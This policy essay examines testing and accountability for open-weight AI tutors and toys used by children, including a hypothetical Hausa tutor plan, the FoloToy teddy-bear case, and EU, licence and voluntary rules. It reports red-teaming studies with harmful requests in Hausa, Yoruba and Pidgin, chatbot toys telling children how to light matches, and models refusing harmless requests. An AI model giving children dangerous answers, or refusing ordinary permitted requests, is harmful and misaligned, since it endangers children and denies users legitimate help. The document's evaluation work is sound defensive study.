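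Of the 150 answers, 147 passed. One of the three failures had an average score above the pass mark but failed because one clinician flagged it. Failing an answer on a single flag is a sensible precaution when experts disagree, and these clinicians agreed very little. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.04 for safety and 0.07 for completeness. One clinician's completeness ratings averaged 2.63, while the other two clinicians' ratings each averaged 3.97.

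Some faults appeared only when the team combined the parts. Adding passages from a clinically checked library to 74 questions improved 11 answers and made 4 worse. One of the worse answers discussed diet when the question was about which health records to keep. Short compatibility checks had succeeded, but on an emulated phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, the system shut the chosen model down while it was loading.

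The test's main weakness is that its 150 answers came from an emulated phone with about 8 gigabytes of memory. The team ran only nine requests on a real phone with 6 gigabytes, to measure speed and memory use. A school buying an AI tutor should have people read answers generated on the laptop its pupils will use.

Running a short functional test first can save the readers' time. Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami (2026) describe one for offline voice assistants in *Offline AI Modules*, with 20 fixed prompts in each language. They also compare a compressed model's answers with the original model's. The prompts cover greetings, simple questions and short instructions, so passing shows that the assistant works but doesn't establish that it is safe.

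An acceptance result applies only to the combination tested. The school or adapter should repeat the test after any change to the weights that voids the result, and after a change to the instruction, guard, library or application. Using the same questions before and after makes small changes easier to detect, because the tester can set aside the questions on which both versions did equally well. Suppose an update changes the results on 12 questions, 10 for the worse and 2 for the better. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Afariogun and colleagues use this method, called an exact McNemar test, to compare compressed models with their originals.

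Someone adapting a model who knows the test questions can train it to pass them, even without meaning to cheat. Okenla and colleagues point out that rerunning the failed questions after a repair shows only that those examples now work. A repeat test therefore also needs some new questions.

### Reading the answers in Hausa or Yoruba

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) sent 500 harmful requests in Hausa to a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights. By their count, it refused every one. But an AI judge rated the language of 96.2 percent of these refusals as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all. It was also unhelpful on most of 200 harmless requests.

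Wang and colleagues had found that the same model complied with 74 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba. The difference may partly reflect how each team counted garbled answers.

Training the model on 10,000 Hausa examples raised the quality score of its refusals from 0.02 to 0.35 out of 1. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 9.6 to 24.5 percent. A panel that measured only how often the model refused harmful requests would have shown no change, because that rate stayed at 100 percent.

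*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) used a marking scheme that avoids this problem. Native speakers judged whether each response was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether the model had understood the request. The study tested six models with 400 harmful requests, each in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates reached 69 percent in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba, largely because the models had not understood the requests. Even Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28 percent of the Yoruba requests.

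An adapter, university or charity can run such a panel without access to the weights. It mainly requires the readers' time, and the work can be distressing. Azime and colleagues paid their readers more than the average daily wage in their countries, and gave them safety training, extra time, breaks and access to support. A panel can still miss problems if its members all speak one dialect, or know the language well but know little about child protection.

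### Borrowing a school's laptop

The most direct way to learn what a school is running is to use one of its devices. An adult tester borrows a laptop set up as pupils use it, or buys the product in a shop, and types scripted questions as a child might ask them. The tester can check the file hash on the same visit. These checks can reveal an update that never arrived, an adult profile left open, a guard that someone removed to free memory, or saved conversations that the next pupil can read.

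To test the reporting route before a child depends on it, the tester can also report an invented fault to a teacher and time how long the report takes to reach the adapter. The tester should tell the adapter that the report is a drill as soon as it arrives, so that nobody starts investigating a child who does not exist.

Visits are expensive, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a common fault. If one laptop in ten has the wrong setup, checking 29 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty laptop. The head teacher should agree to the visits in advance without knowing the date, because a school that expects a tester may fix problems first. The main limit is that adult testers can only imitate children, and they may write clearer questions and give up sooner than a worried eleven-year-old would.

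### Guards that anyone can remove

A guard on the device can protect pupils from faults that earlier tests missed. Casper and colleagues leave such filters out of their list of safeguards specific to open models, because anyone who has the weights can switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges this weakness but recommends releasing guards with open models, because they can reduce accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, and other developers can build them into products.

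The institute's view fits schools well, since a school has little reason to disable a guard unless it slows every answer or blocks biology homework. A guard's accuracy in the local language therefore affects both how much it catches and whether the school keeps using it.

Few good guards fit on a school laptop. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes guards that apply whatever written policy the deployer provides, which would let a ministry add rules about children. But even the smaller guard has 20 billion weights, and OpenAI says both can be slow and need a lot of computing power. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content needs the slower check.

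OpenAI also tested the smaller guard on exam questions in 14 languages. At its highest effort setting, it scored 52.6 percent in Yoruba and 63.5 percent in Swahili, against an average of 76.8 percent. These scores measure general knowledge, not how well the guard labels harmful text, and the test did not include Hausa. Azime and colleagues' much smaller guard covers Hausa, but a school would need to test its accuracy before using it.

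The deployer also has to decide what a pupil sees when the guard flags a message. A pupil who mentions self-harm and sees only an error is left without help. A short message in Hausa, written by local professionals and naming an adult at the school, would be safer and would not depend on how well the model writes Hausa.

### Logs that wait for a connection

*Edge-Native LLMs* (Tetteh, 2026) proposes O-FedSync, a delayed-synchronisation system for AI tutors in rural schools. The tutor runs on computers in the phone network near the school and exchanges updates with a central server when its connection to that server is working. Tetteh lists fresh lessons, teacher feedback and audits among the benefits.

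The estimated saving in data is large. Tetteh assumes 50 tablets, each used for 20 sessions a day with 25 seconds of speech per session, for a total of 25,000 seconds. At 32 kilobits per second in each direction, a cloud tutor would transfer about 200 megabytes a day, or 205 with some accompanying text. O-FedSync would transfer 2 to 20 megabytes. These figures were calculated, not measured in a school trial. There is some practical evidence from HelpMum's assistant that the approach can work. After the connection returned, Okenla and colleagues recorded 46 successful transfers of stored data in 47 attempts.

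Sending less data does not by itself protect privacy. Two megabytes split among 1,000 sessions is about two kilobytes each, and a transcript of 25 seconds of speech needs less than one kilobyte. Even the smallest version of O-FedSync could therefore send every word the children said. Tetteh describes the synchronisation as "privacy-aware" but does not specify what it would leave out.

Developers can also reuse logs for new purposes. HelpMum built its assistant's library from 36,636 records of conversations with its earlier chatbots, after cleaning them and having clinicians check them. Real questions probably made the library more useful, but a parent who agrees to safety monitoring has not necessarily agreed to let a developer use a child's conversations to build another product.

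A log can provide most of the safety benefit without recording conversations. The log format that Afariogun and colleagues designed records the device, model, compression format, speed and errors, but nothing the user said. A school could add the file hash and a count of guard alerts. It should combine its counts with those from several other schools, because a single self-harm alert from a class of twelve may identify the child. Full text should leave the device only when a pupil or teacher chooses to report an answer, with the family's agreement where possible. With these limits, the log will miss dangerous answers that neither the guard nor the user detects. That is a real loss, but a smaller harm than collecting every child's private questions to find them.

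Delayed logs cannot protect a child who is in danger now, because if a message about abuse waits a week for a connection, help will arrive a week late.

### What the original developer could test

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, resistance to tampering, evaluation, staged release and provenance. They focus on people who deliberately make a model harmful, but also note that harmless fine-tuning can cause harmful behaviour.

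Six of the problems are most relevant to accidents. Four concern evaluation: building reliable tests for altered models, deciding which alterations to test, finding redundant tests, and checking thousands of models at a reasonable cost. The other two are making watermarks survive ordinary changes and tracing which models a model was derived from. Work on removing dangerous knowledge matters less for accidents, because a model without knowledge of weapons can still give a frightened child bad advice.

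To apply the evaluation proposals to accidents, a developer could test the changes that adapters usually make. Before releasing a model, it could fine-tune copies on harmless lessons in several languages, compress them, and publish how their safety behaviour changed. The results would not replace tests of the final Hausa tutor, but they would show adapters where problems might arise. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of a tampered model, and those used deliberately adversarial training. None of the ten developers reported staged release or provenance methods, though some may have used them without reporting them.

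Staged release means giving a few people access first and watching for problems before releasing the weights to everyone. Some technical versions split the model between a server and the user's device. These cannot work offline because the two must exchange data for every fragment of text. A trial in a few schools is more practical. Families could agree to share conversations during the trial, which may be the developer's only chance to see how children use the model.

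According to the UK AI Security Institute, the most important measures include selecting training data carefully and auditing models with full access to them. Open models are easier to audit this way, since a university can inspect and alter the weights without the developer's permission.

### An illustration: checking a Hausa tutor

In this hypothetical plan, a charity has fine-tuned an open model with four billion weights on Hausa lessons and compressed it to four bits per weight. An education ministry wants to put the model on shared laptops in 200 schools, for pupils aged 10 to 14.

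The charity first gives the ministry the name of the original model, a description of the training data, and copies of the model files, system instruction, guard and application. The ministry calculates its own hashes and allows no changes during the test. It then collects answers offline on one of the cheapest laptops in its schools, with the pupils' settings.

| Questions | Answers to read |
|---|---|
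| 300 Hausa questions to which a bad answer could hurt a child | 300 |
| 100 harmless Hausa questions, some of which sound dangerous | 100 |
| 100 of the first 300, repeated in English and in mixed Hausa and English | 200 |
| 30 Hausa conversations of five turns each | 150 |
| The same 100 in Hausa, put to the uncompressed tutor and the original open model | 200 |
| Total | 950 |

Teachers, nurses and child-protection workers write the 300 questions in Hausa instead of translating them. The questions describe different situations, and some leave out the hooked letters ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, as people often do when typing. The last group of answers helps show whether a problem came from the original model, the fine-tuning or the compression.

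Three native Hausa speakers read every answer without knowing which version produced it. They mark whether the model understood, whether the answer could cause harm, whether it suits the child's age and names a safe adult when needed, and whether the Hausa is clear. A child-protection specialist who reads Hausa decides every case a reader flags. At two minutes per answer, the three readers need 95 hours in total, or about 16 six-hour person-days. If the laptop is as fast as HelpMum's phone, producing the answers takes less than four hours.

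The tutor passes if the specialist confirms no dangerous answers among the 300, at least 270 of them are fully suitable, and the tutor refuses no more than 5 of the 100 harmless questions. With no failures in 300, a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent on similar questions remains plausible. Even a tutor that fails on only 2 in 1,000 questions would be rejected about 45 percent of the time. Allowing one failure with the same assurance would take 473 questions.

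A small model would quite likely fail, because similar models did badly on children's questions in Urdu and Swahili. The ministry could then offer the tutor only to teachers, or have the guard answer sensitive questions with a fixed message. Either version would need its own test with new questions.

If the tutor passes, ten schools with 100 laptops use it for one term. Testers visit without notice, check 29 randomly chosen laptops, ask ten scripted questions on each, and report one invented fault at every school. The laptops send only file hashes, error counts and guard alerts, which the ministry combines across schools. It sets the conditions for withdrawal before the pilot starts:

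- If the specialist confirms one answer that encourages self-harm or sends a child back to an abuser, pupils' access stops in every school until a corrected version passes.
- If a laptop has the wrong file, instruction or guard, the school stops using it. If testers find two, the ministry checks all 100.
- If fewer than eight of the ten invented faults reach the charity within two weeks, the tutor does not go to the other 190 schools.
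- If the charity changes the tutor without a new test, or stops maintaining it, the ministry withdraws its approval.

Stopping an offline tutor takes preparation too. The ministry keeps a phone number for each head teacher and sends corrected versions on memory cards. The application also requires a new code every term, which the ministry sends by text message. Without it, the tutor stops running within a few months, even on a laptop that nobody remembers to update. Someone determined could remove that lock, but it would protect a school that missed the warning.

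## Who answers for a model after release

A fault in a model does less damage if someone is obliged and able to act on it. The company behind a hosted model can at least cut off a customer, as OpenAI did to the maker of a talking teddy bear. The same case shows that it can be hard for outsiders to learn which model a child is talking to.

### The FoloToy case

Kumma is a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of three AI toys for children aged 3 to 12. Kumma did worst, explaining how to light matches and discussing sexual subjects at length. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* that the bear used GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, and that OpenAI soon suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy took all its products off sale and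 announced a safety audit of them.

By 12 December, Kumma was back on sale. Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, reports that PIRG no longer found the earlier content and that OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the suspension.

When PIRG returned to the subject in March 2026, FoloToy was advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, gives three possible explanations: FoloToy was advertising falsely, had opened a new account under another name, or was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. PIRG could not establish which. GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model, so the advertisement would be misleading in the third case too.

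If the advertisement was false, the suspension had worked. If FoloToy had a new account, OpenAI could look for it and close it, but if the bear ran on downloaded weights, OpenAI would have no account to close.

PIRG also tested how easily a new customer could get access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

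Suspension is still a strong measure. Kumma could use GPT-4o only by sending requests to OpenAI's servers under an account that OpenAI could identify. Once OpenAI rejected those requests, every bear already sold lost access to the model without parents having to do anything. But an outside group had to find the fault first, and a banned customer could probably sign up again.

A downloaded model sends no requests to its developer. The developer can end the licence, demand that the user delete the file, and ask websites to remove it, but none of this stops a copy on a school laptop from running. The termly code in the hypothetical Hausa plan would stop it, but only because the charity and the ministry built the code into their own application.

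### Explaining, correcting and facing consequences

Accountability means that someone has a duty to explain what happened and why, the ability to correct it, and something to lose if they do neither.

Accountability differs from causal responsibility, which concerns whose actions contributed to a harm. OpenAI trained the model and FoloToy put it in a bear called Kumma, so both contributed to what the bear told children. A parent who bought the bear also contributed, but nobody would ask the parent to account for its answers. Accountability also differs from legal liability, which is what a court can make someone pay or do. A head teacher may have to explain a bad choice of software to parents even though no law requires the school to compensate anyone.

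Explanation, correction and penalties can come separately. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter sent to six toymakers, including FoloToy, after two US senators had asked them about their safeguards. The experts and organizations asked the companies to publish their replies to the senators. A published reply would give some explanation, but the group could neither correct a toy nor penalise a company that didn't publish one.

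Several organisations usually share the work of explaining, correcting and withdrawing an open model. In the Hausa plan, a charity fine-tunes a model with four billion weights for a language that the developer never tested. The developer can explain the original training but cannot correct the copies on the laptops. The charity can correct the Hausa version, but may not know whether a fault came from its own lessons or from the original model. The ministry can withdraw the tutor but cannot explain or repair it. If a child's family asked about a fault, all three could honestly answer that they don't know.

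### Should developers answer because children's use is foreseeable?

The argument has three premises.

1. A company should answer for harm that it could have foreseen and reduced at reasonable cost.
2. Developers can foresee that children will use their models.
3. They can reduce the harm more cheaply than anyone else, because a better original model benefits everyone who builds on it.

The second premise is hard to dispute. PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading companies' models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. At least five were advertised as using Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for minors. Park (2026), PIRG's president, argues that AI companies should not be able to outsource child safety to firms the public knows nothing about.

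The first premise is the problem, because almost any use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in general terms, so foreseeability alone would make the developer responsible for everything anyone did with it. The developer could foresee that somebody would fine-tune the model on Hausa lessons, but not that one charity's training run would produce a tutor that sends a child back to an abuser.

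A narrower duty avoids this problem. The developer would answer for what it could have found out before release, including how the unaltered model responds to children, how ordinary fine-tuning changes it, and which languages the tests covered. A developer that advertises training on more than 140 languages should expect people to use the model in some it did not test.

This version would help the charity without burdening it. Before choosing a model, the charity could see that nobody had tested it in Hausa and that harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals in other languages. But a warning must not satisfy a developer's whole duty, because developers could then label every model "not tested for children" and have no further responsibility.

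### Should responsibility follow control?

Another argument is that adapters and deployers should bear most of the responsibility, because people can fairly answer only for what they can control. Once the model has been downloaded, the charity controls the weights and the ministry controls the laptops, the age setting and the guard, so on this view they should answer for the tutor.

OpenAI has taken a similar position on toys, describing the safety of minors as the toymakers' responsibility, Landymore reports. But according to Futurism, OpenAI told reporters that its rules bind every developer using its hosted models and that it monitors and enforces them. Under the control argument, its ability to monitor and enforce those rules makes OpenAI more responsible for the toy bear Kumma than it would be for a bear running on downloaded weights.

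This would let a developer shed responsibility by giving up control. But the developer controlled the decision to publish the weights and knew it could not recall them. It should therefore answer for that decision and for the state of the model at release, even if it no longer answers for later changes.

Control over a model is also of limited use without knowledge of how it was trained or money to compensate people it harms. The charity can change any weight in the model, but it did not see the original training data. If a court ordered it to compensate a family, it might simply close.

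The Hausa test in the plan needs about 95 hours of paid reading for each version. A charity that released three versions a year in each of four languages would need 1,140 hours, or 190 six-hour days, not counting paid work to write questions or judge child-protection cases. Many small organisations would drop the smaller languages first. Pupils might then have only an unadapted model that handles their language badly, or no tutor at all.

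This is the best reason for caution about heavy duties, but it assumes that the tutor does more good than harm, and the projects described earlier have not yet published any learning gains. A tutor that gives dangerous answers does not serve a language's speakers well, and lighter rules for small languages would give the least protection to the children whom tests have covered least.

Reducing the work the test requires would be better than exempting the charity from it. A university could write one set of Hausa questions for every adapter to use, although someone would still have to read each version's answers. Duties could also grow with the number of pupils. A supervised trial with 20 children might need a named contact and a teacher who reads every conversation, while a tutor for 200 schools would need the full test.

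### Should release depend on demonstrated safety?

The argument for checking a model before release is that nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. An irreversible step calls for better evidence than a reversible one. If tests can provide that evidence, developers should have to show that their models pass them before publishing the weights.

A French government panel recommended that experts from several fields check generative AI for non-professional use before it reaches the market, according to EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026).

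Tests of the original model probably cannot provide the evidence, though. They cannot cover a Hausa version that does not exist yet, and their results no longer apply once somebody fine-tunes the model. Passing them would be, at best, necessary but not sufficient.

A gate could also harm speakers of small languages considerably. If each of 140 languages needed 95 hours of reading, the total would be 13,300 hours, or roughly a year's reading for ten people. Google could afford that, but supporting only the 20 languages with the most customers would be cheaper, and a rule that applied only to supported languages would give developers a reason to do so. A gate on new releases also wouldn't remove old models, such as the Qwen2.5 model in the Arapai pilot. A school might keep that model longer if testing delayed its replacement.

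These objections are weaker against requiring proof of safety before a model is deployed in schools. By then the language, the fine-tuning and the age group are known, and a ministry can start with ten schools and still stop. The charity would need to prove the model safe for children only when it offered the tutor to pupils, so it could publish the weights for other researchers without that proof. A check on the original weights makes more sense for dangers that do not depend on language or on a school's choices, such as help with building weapons.

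### Should buyers and download sites set conditions?

Public buyers can hold suppliers accountable without waiting for a new law. An education ministry chooses software for many schools at once, so it can refuse to buy any tutor unless its supplier names the original model, shares the test results and promises corrections. The ministry could also pay for the Hausa readers, which would remove most of the burden on the charity.

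However, schools get many tools without buying them. A teacher can download an AI tutor for free, and a ministry that receives software through a donation or partnership may hesitate to make demands. The conditions would therefore have to cover all software installed on school devices, including free software.

Download sites reach more adapters but know less about the pupils. Hugging Face could require each publisher to state the original model, the languages tested, and whether anyone has tested the model's answers to children. Publishers that had done no testing could say so, which would be useful for a school to know. The charity could provide this information in an hour.

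A form records a publisher's answers but doesn't prove they are true. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children. A download site could use such a list to send fault notices, and a false answer would give it grounds to remove the model. Removal would not delete copies on memory cards, and the publisher could move to another site.

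The objections suggest dividing the duties according to what each party can know and change. The developer would publish its test results by language and age group, keep a contact for reporting faults, and warn the groups it knows have adapted its model. The charity would test the finished tutor in Hausa and correct or withdraw it if necessary. The ministry would control whether pupils can use it. If the developer ignored a serious fault, ministries could stop accepting tutors built on its models, though this would matter less to Google than losing one contract would to the charity.

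### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act covers open models but exempts them from some duties. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 lifts the first two duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk".

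The exemption treats openness as a substitute for documentation, but the charity cannot tell from published weights whether anyone tested the model in Hausa. Gemma 4's Apache licence counts as free and open-source, but Gemma 3's licence may not, because it restricts how people may use the model. Google may therefore, perversely, owe adapters less documentation for the newer model.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider in law, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, which is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of training computation is

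operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Google trained the Gemma 3 model with four billion weights on about 4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 9.6 × 10²² operations. If the charity trained it on 433 million tokens, as the BYOL team did for Chichewa, one pass would take about 1.04 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.01 percent of the original. The charity would need more than 3,000 times as much computation to cross the threshold.

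The amount of computing power used to modify a model does not reliably indicate how much its safety behaviour has changed. Training on 1,000 harmless examples doubled a small model's compliance with harmful requests. The original version of that model may also fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because its estimated training compute is slightly below the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as an indicative minimum.

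The Act has separate rules for complete AI systems. It mostly exempts open-source systems, but not from its ban on exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or its rules for high-risk uses. If the charity supplied schools in the EU and its tutor evaluated what pupils had learned, the charity would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, it would have to manage risks, keep documentation, and consider whether the system could harm people under 18.

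Liability comes under another law, a revised EU directive that treats software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets people claim for medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A charity that gives away its AI tutor would probably be exempt, but a company that sells a toy containing the same model could be liable for a defect.

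### What licences require

Licences bind the people who download a model much more than the developer. Under Google's terms for Gemma 3, anyone who distributes an altered version must pass on the restrictions on use and mark the files as changed. Google can end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot remotely restrict a copy running on an offline laptop.

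Apache 2.0, the licence for Gemma 4, requires people to keep the legal notices and mark changed files. It does not restrict how the model is used, and it disclaims warranties and most liability. Neither licence requires safety tests in a new language or a warning to existing users after someone finds a fault. A pupil's family could not normally enforce either licence, because the agreement is between the developer and whoever downloaded the model.

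### US proposals and voluntary promises

Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describe the commitments as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the commitments centre on independent audits and strong internal controls. Several signatories publish open-weight models. An audit could examine one of these models before release, but the developer's internal controls cannot extend to copies that other people run.

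Proposals to protect children mostly concern toys. Public Citizen, a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would ban all AI toys (*AI is not a Toy*). The ban would cover a toy bear running on open weights as well as one using a hosted model, but probably not a tutor on a laptop. Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published a letter that raises concerns about how AI toys are marketed and whether they comply with COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. That law matters less for a tutor that sends no data anywhere, even if its answers are bad.

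The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration on advanced models, followed on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, the French developer Mistral, and Hugging Face. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. A small tutor is not an advanced model in this sense, and a shutdown mechanism on the developer's servers would not affect it anyway.

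The Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children is the commitment closest to the subject. Its sponsor is a coalition of 18 states and several United Nations agencies. France, Spain and Kenya launched the coalition in July 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). The charter appeared on 10 November. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026) lists its contents as common principles, a commitment to independent research, and annexes on organising the research and reporting the results. OpenAI announces in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* that it has signed the charter and committed $2 million to the research network. Researchers are to keep control of their conclusions and publish negative results.

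It is uncertain whether the charter covers open-weight models, because neither its section headings nor OpenAI's summary mentions them. A company could read a promise of safe, age-appropriate AI as applying to every model it publishes, or only to the products it runs. It is also uncertain whether models will be tested before release. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reports that President Macron had announced the "pre-certification" of models before children use them, but that the charter leaves such tests to the companies, "where relevant". The newspaper is written entirely by AI and is weak evidence on its own, though EconoTimes also describes the commitments as voluntary.

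The table shows how these rules and promises would apply to the Hausa charity if it worked only in Nigeria.

| Rule or promise | Force | Open-weight models | Effect on the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Covered, with exemptions | None unless it supplies the EU market |
| Gemma 3 terms | Contract | Covered | Must pass on Google's restrictions and mark its changes |
| Apache 2.0 | Contract | Covered | Must keep the notices and mark its changes |
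| White House accord | Voluntary | Uncertain | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Uncertain, and limited to advanced models | None |
| Children's charter | Voluntary | Uncertain | None unless it signs, though it could use the research |

Only the licences would bind the charity, and it could comply with either one without asking its tutor a single question in Hausa.

### OpenAI's proposed institute

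In June 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for an international body to share evidence and guidance on youth AI safety. It suggests either creating a new institute or giving an existing national one a global mandate. It also sets out nine principles for companies but does not mention open-weight models.

Several of the principles depend on a connection between the company and the child. Companies should estimate a user's age, for example, and notify parents of serious situations when appropriate. An application on a shared laptop could use a fixed age setting, but it could not alert a parent while offline. OpenAI also wants yearly risk assessments to draw on evidence from actual use. A hosted service can get this evidence from its logs, but the developer of an offline model would have to arrange studies in schools.

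Other principles would work better for open models. A developer can publish its safety policies without seeing any conversations, and an outside auditor can examine downloaded weights. OpenAI wants audits to follow common standards so that different countries can use the results. These standards would help the Hausa charity most if they specified how to test an adapted model and if the institute paid for native speakers to read the answers, but OpenAI's proposal includes neither measure.
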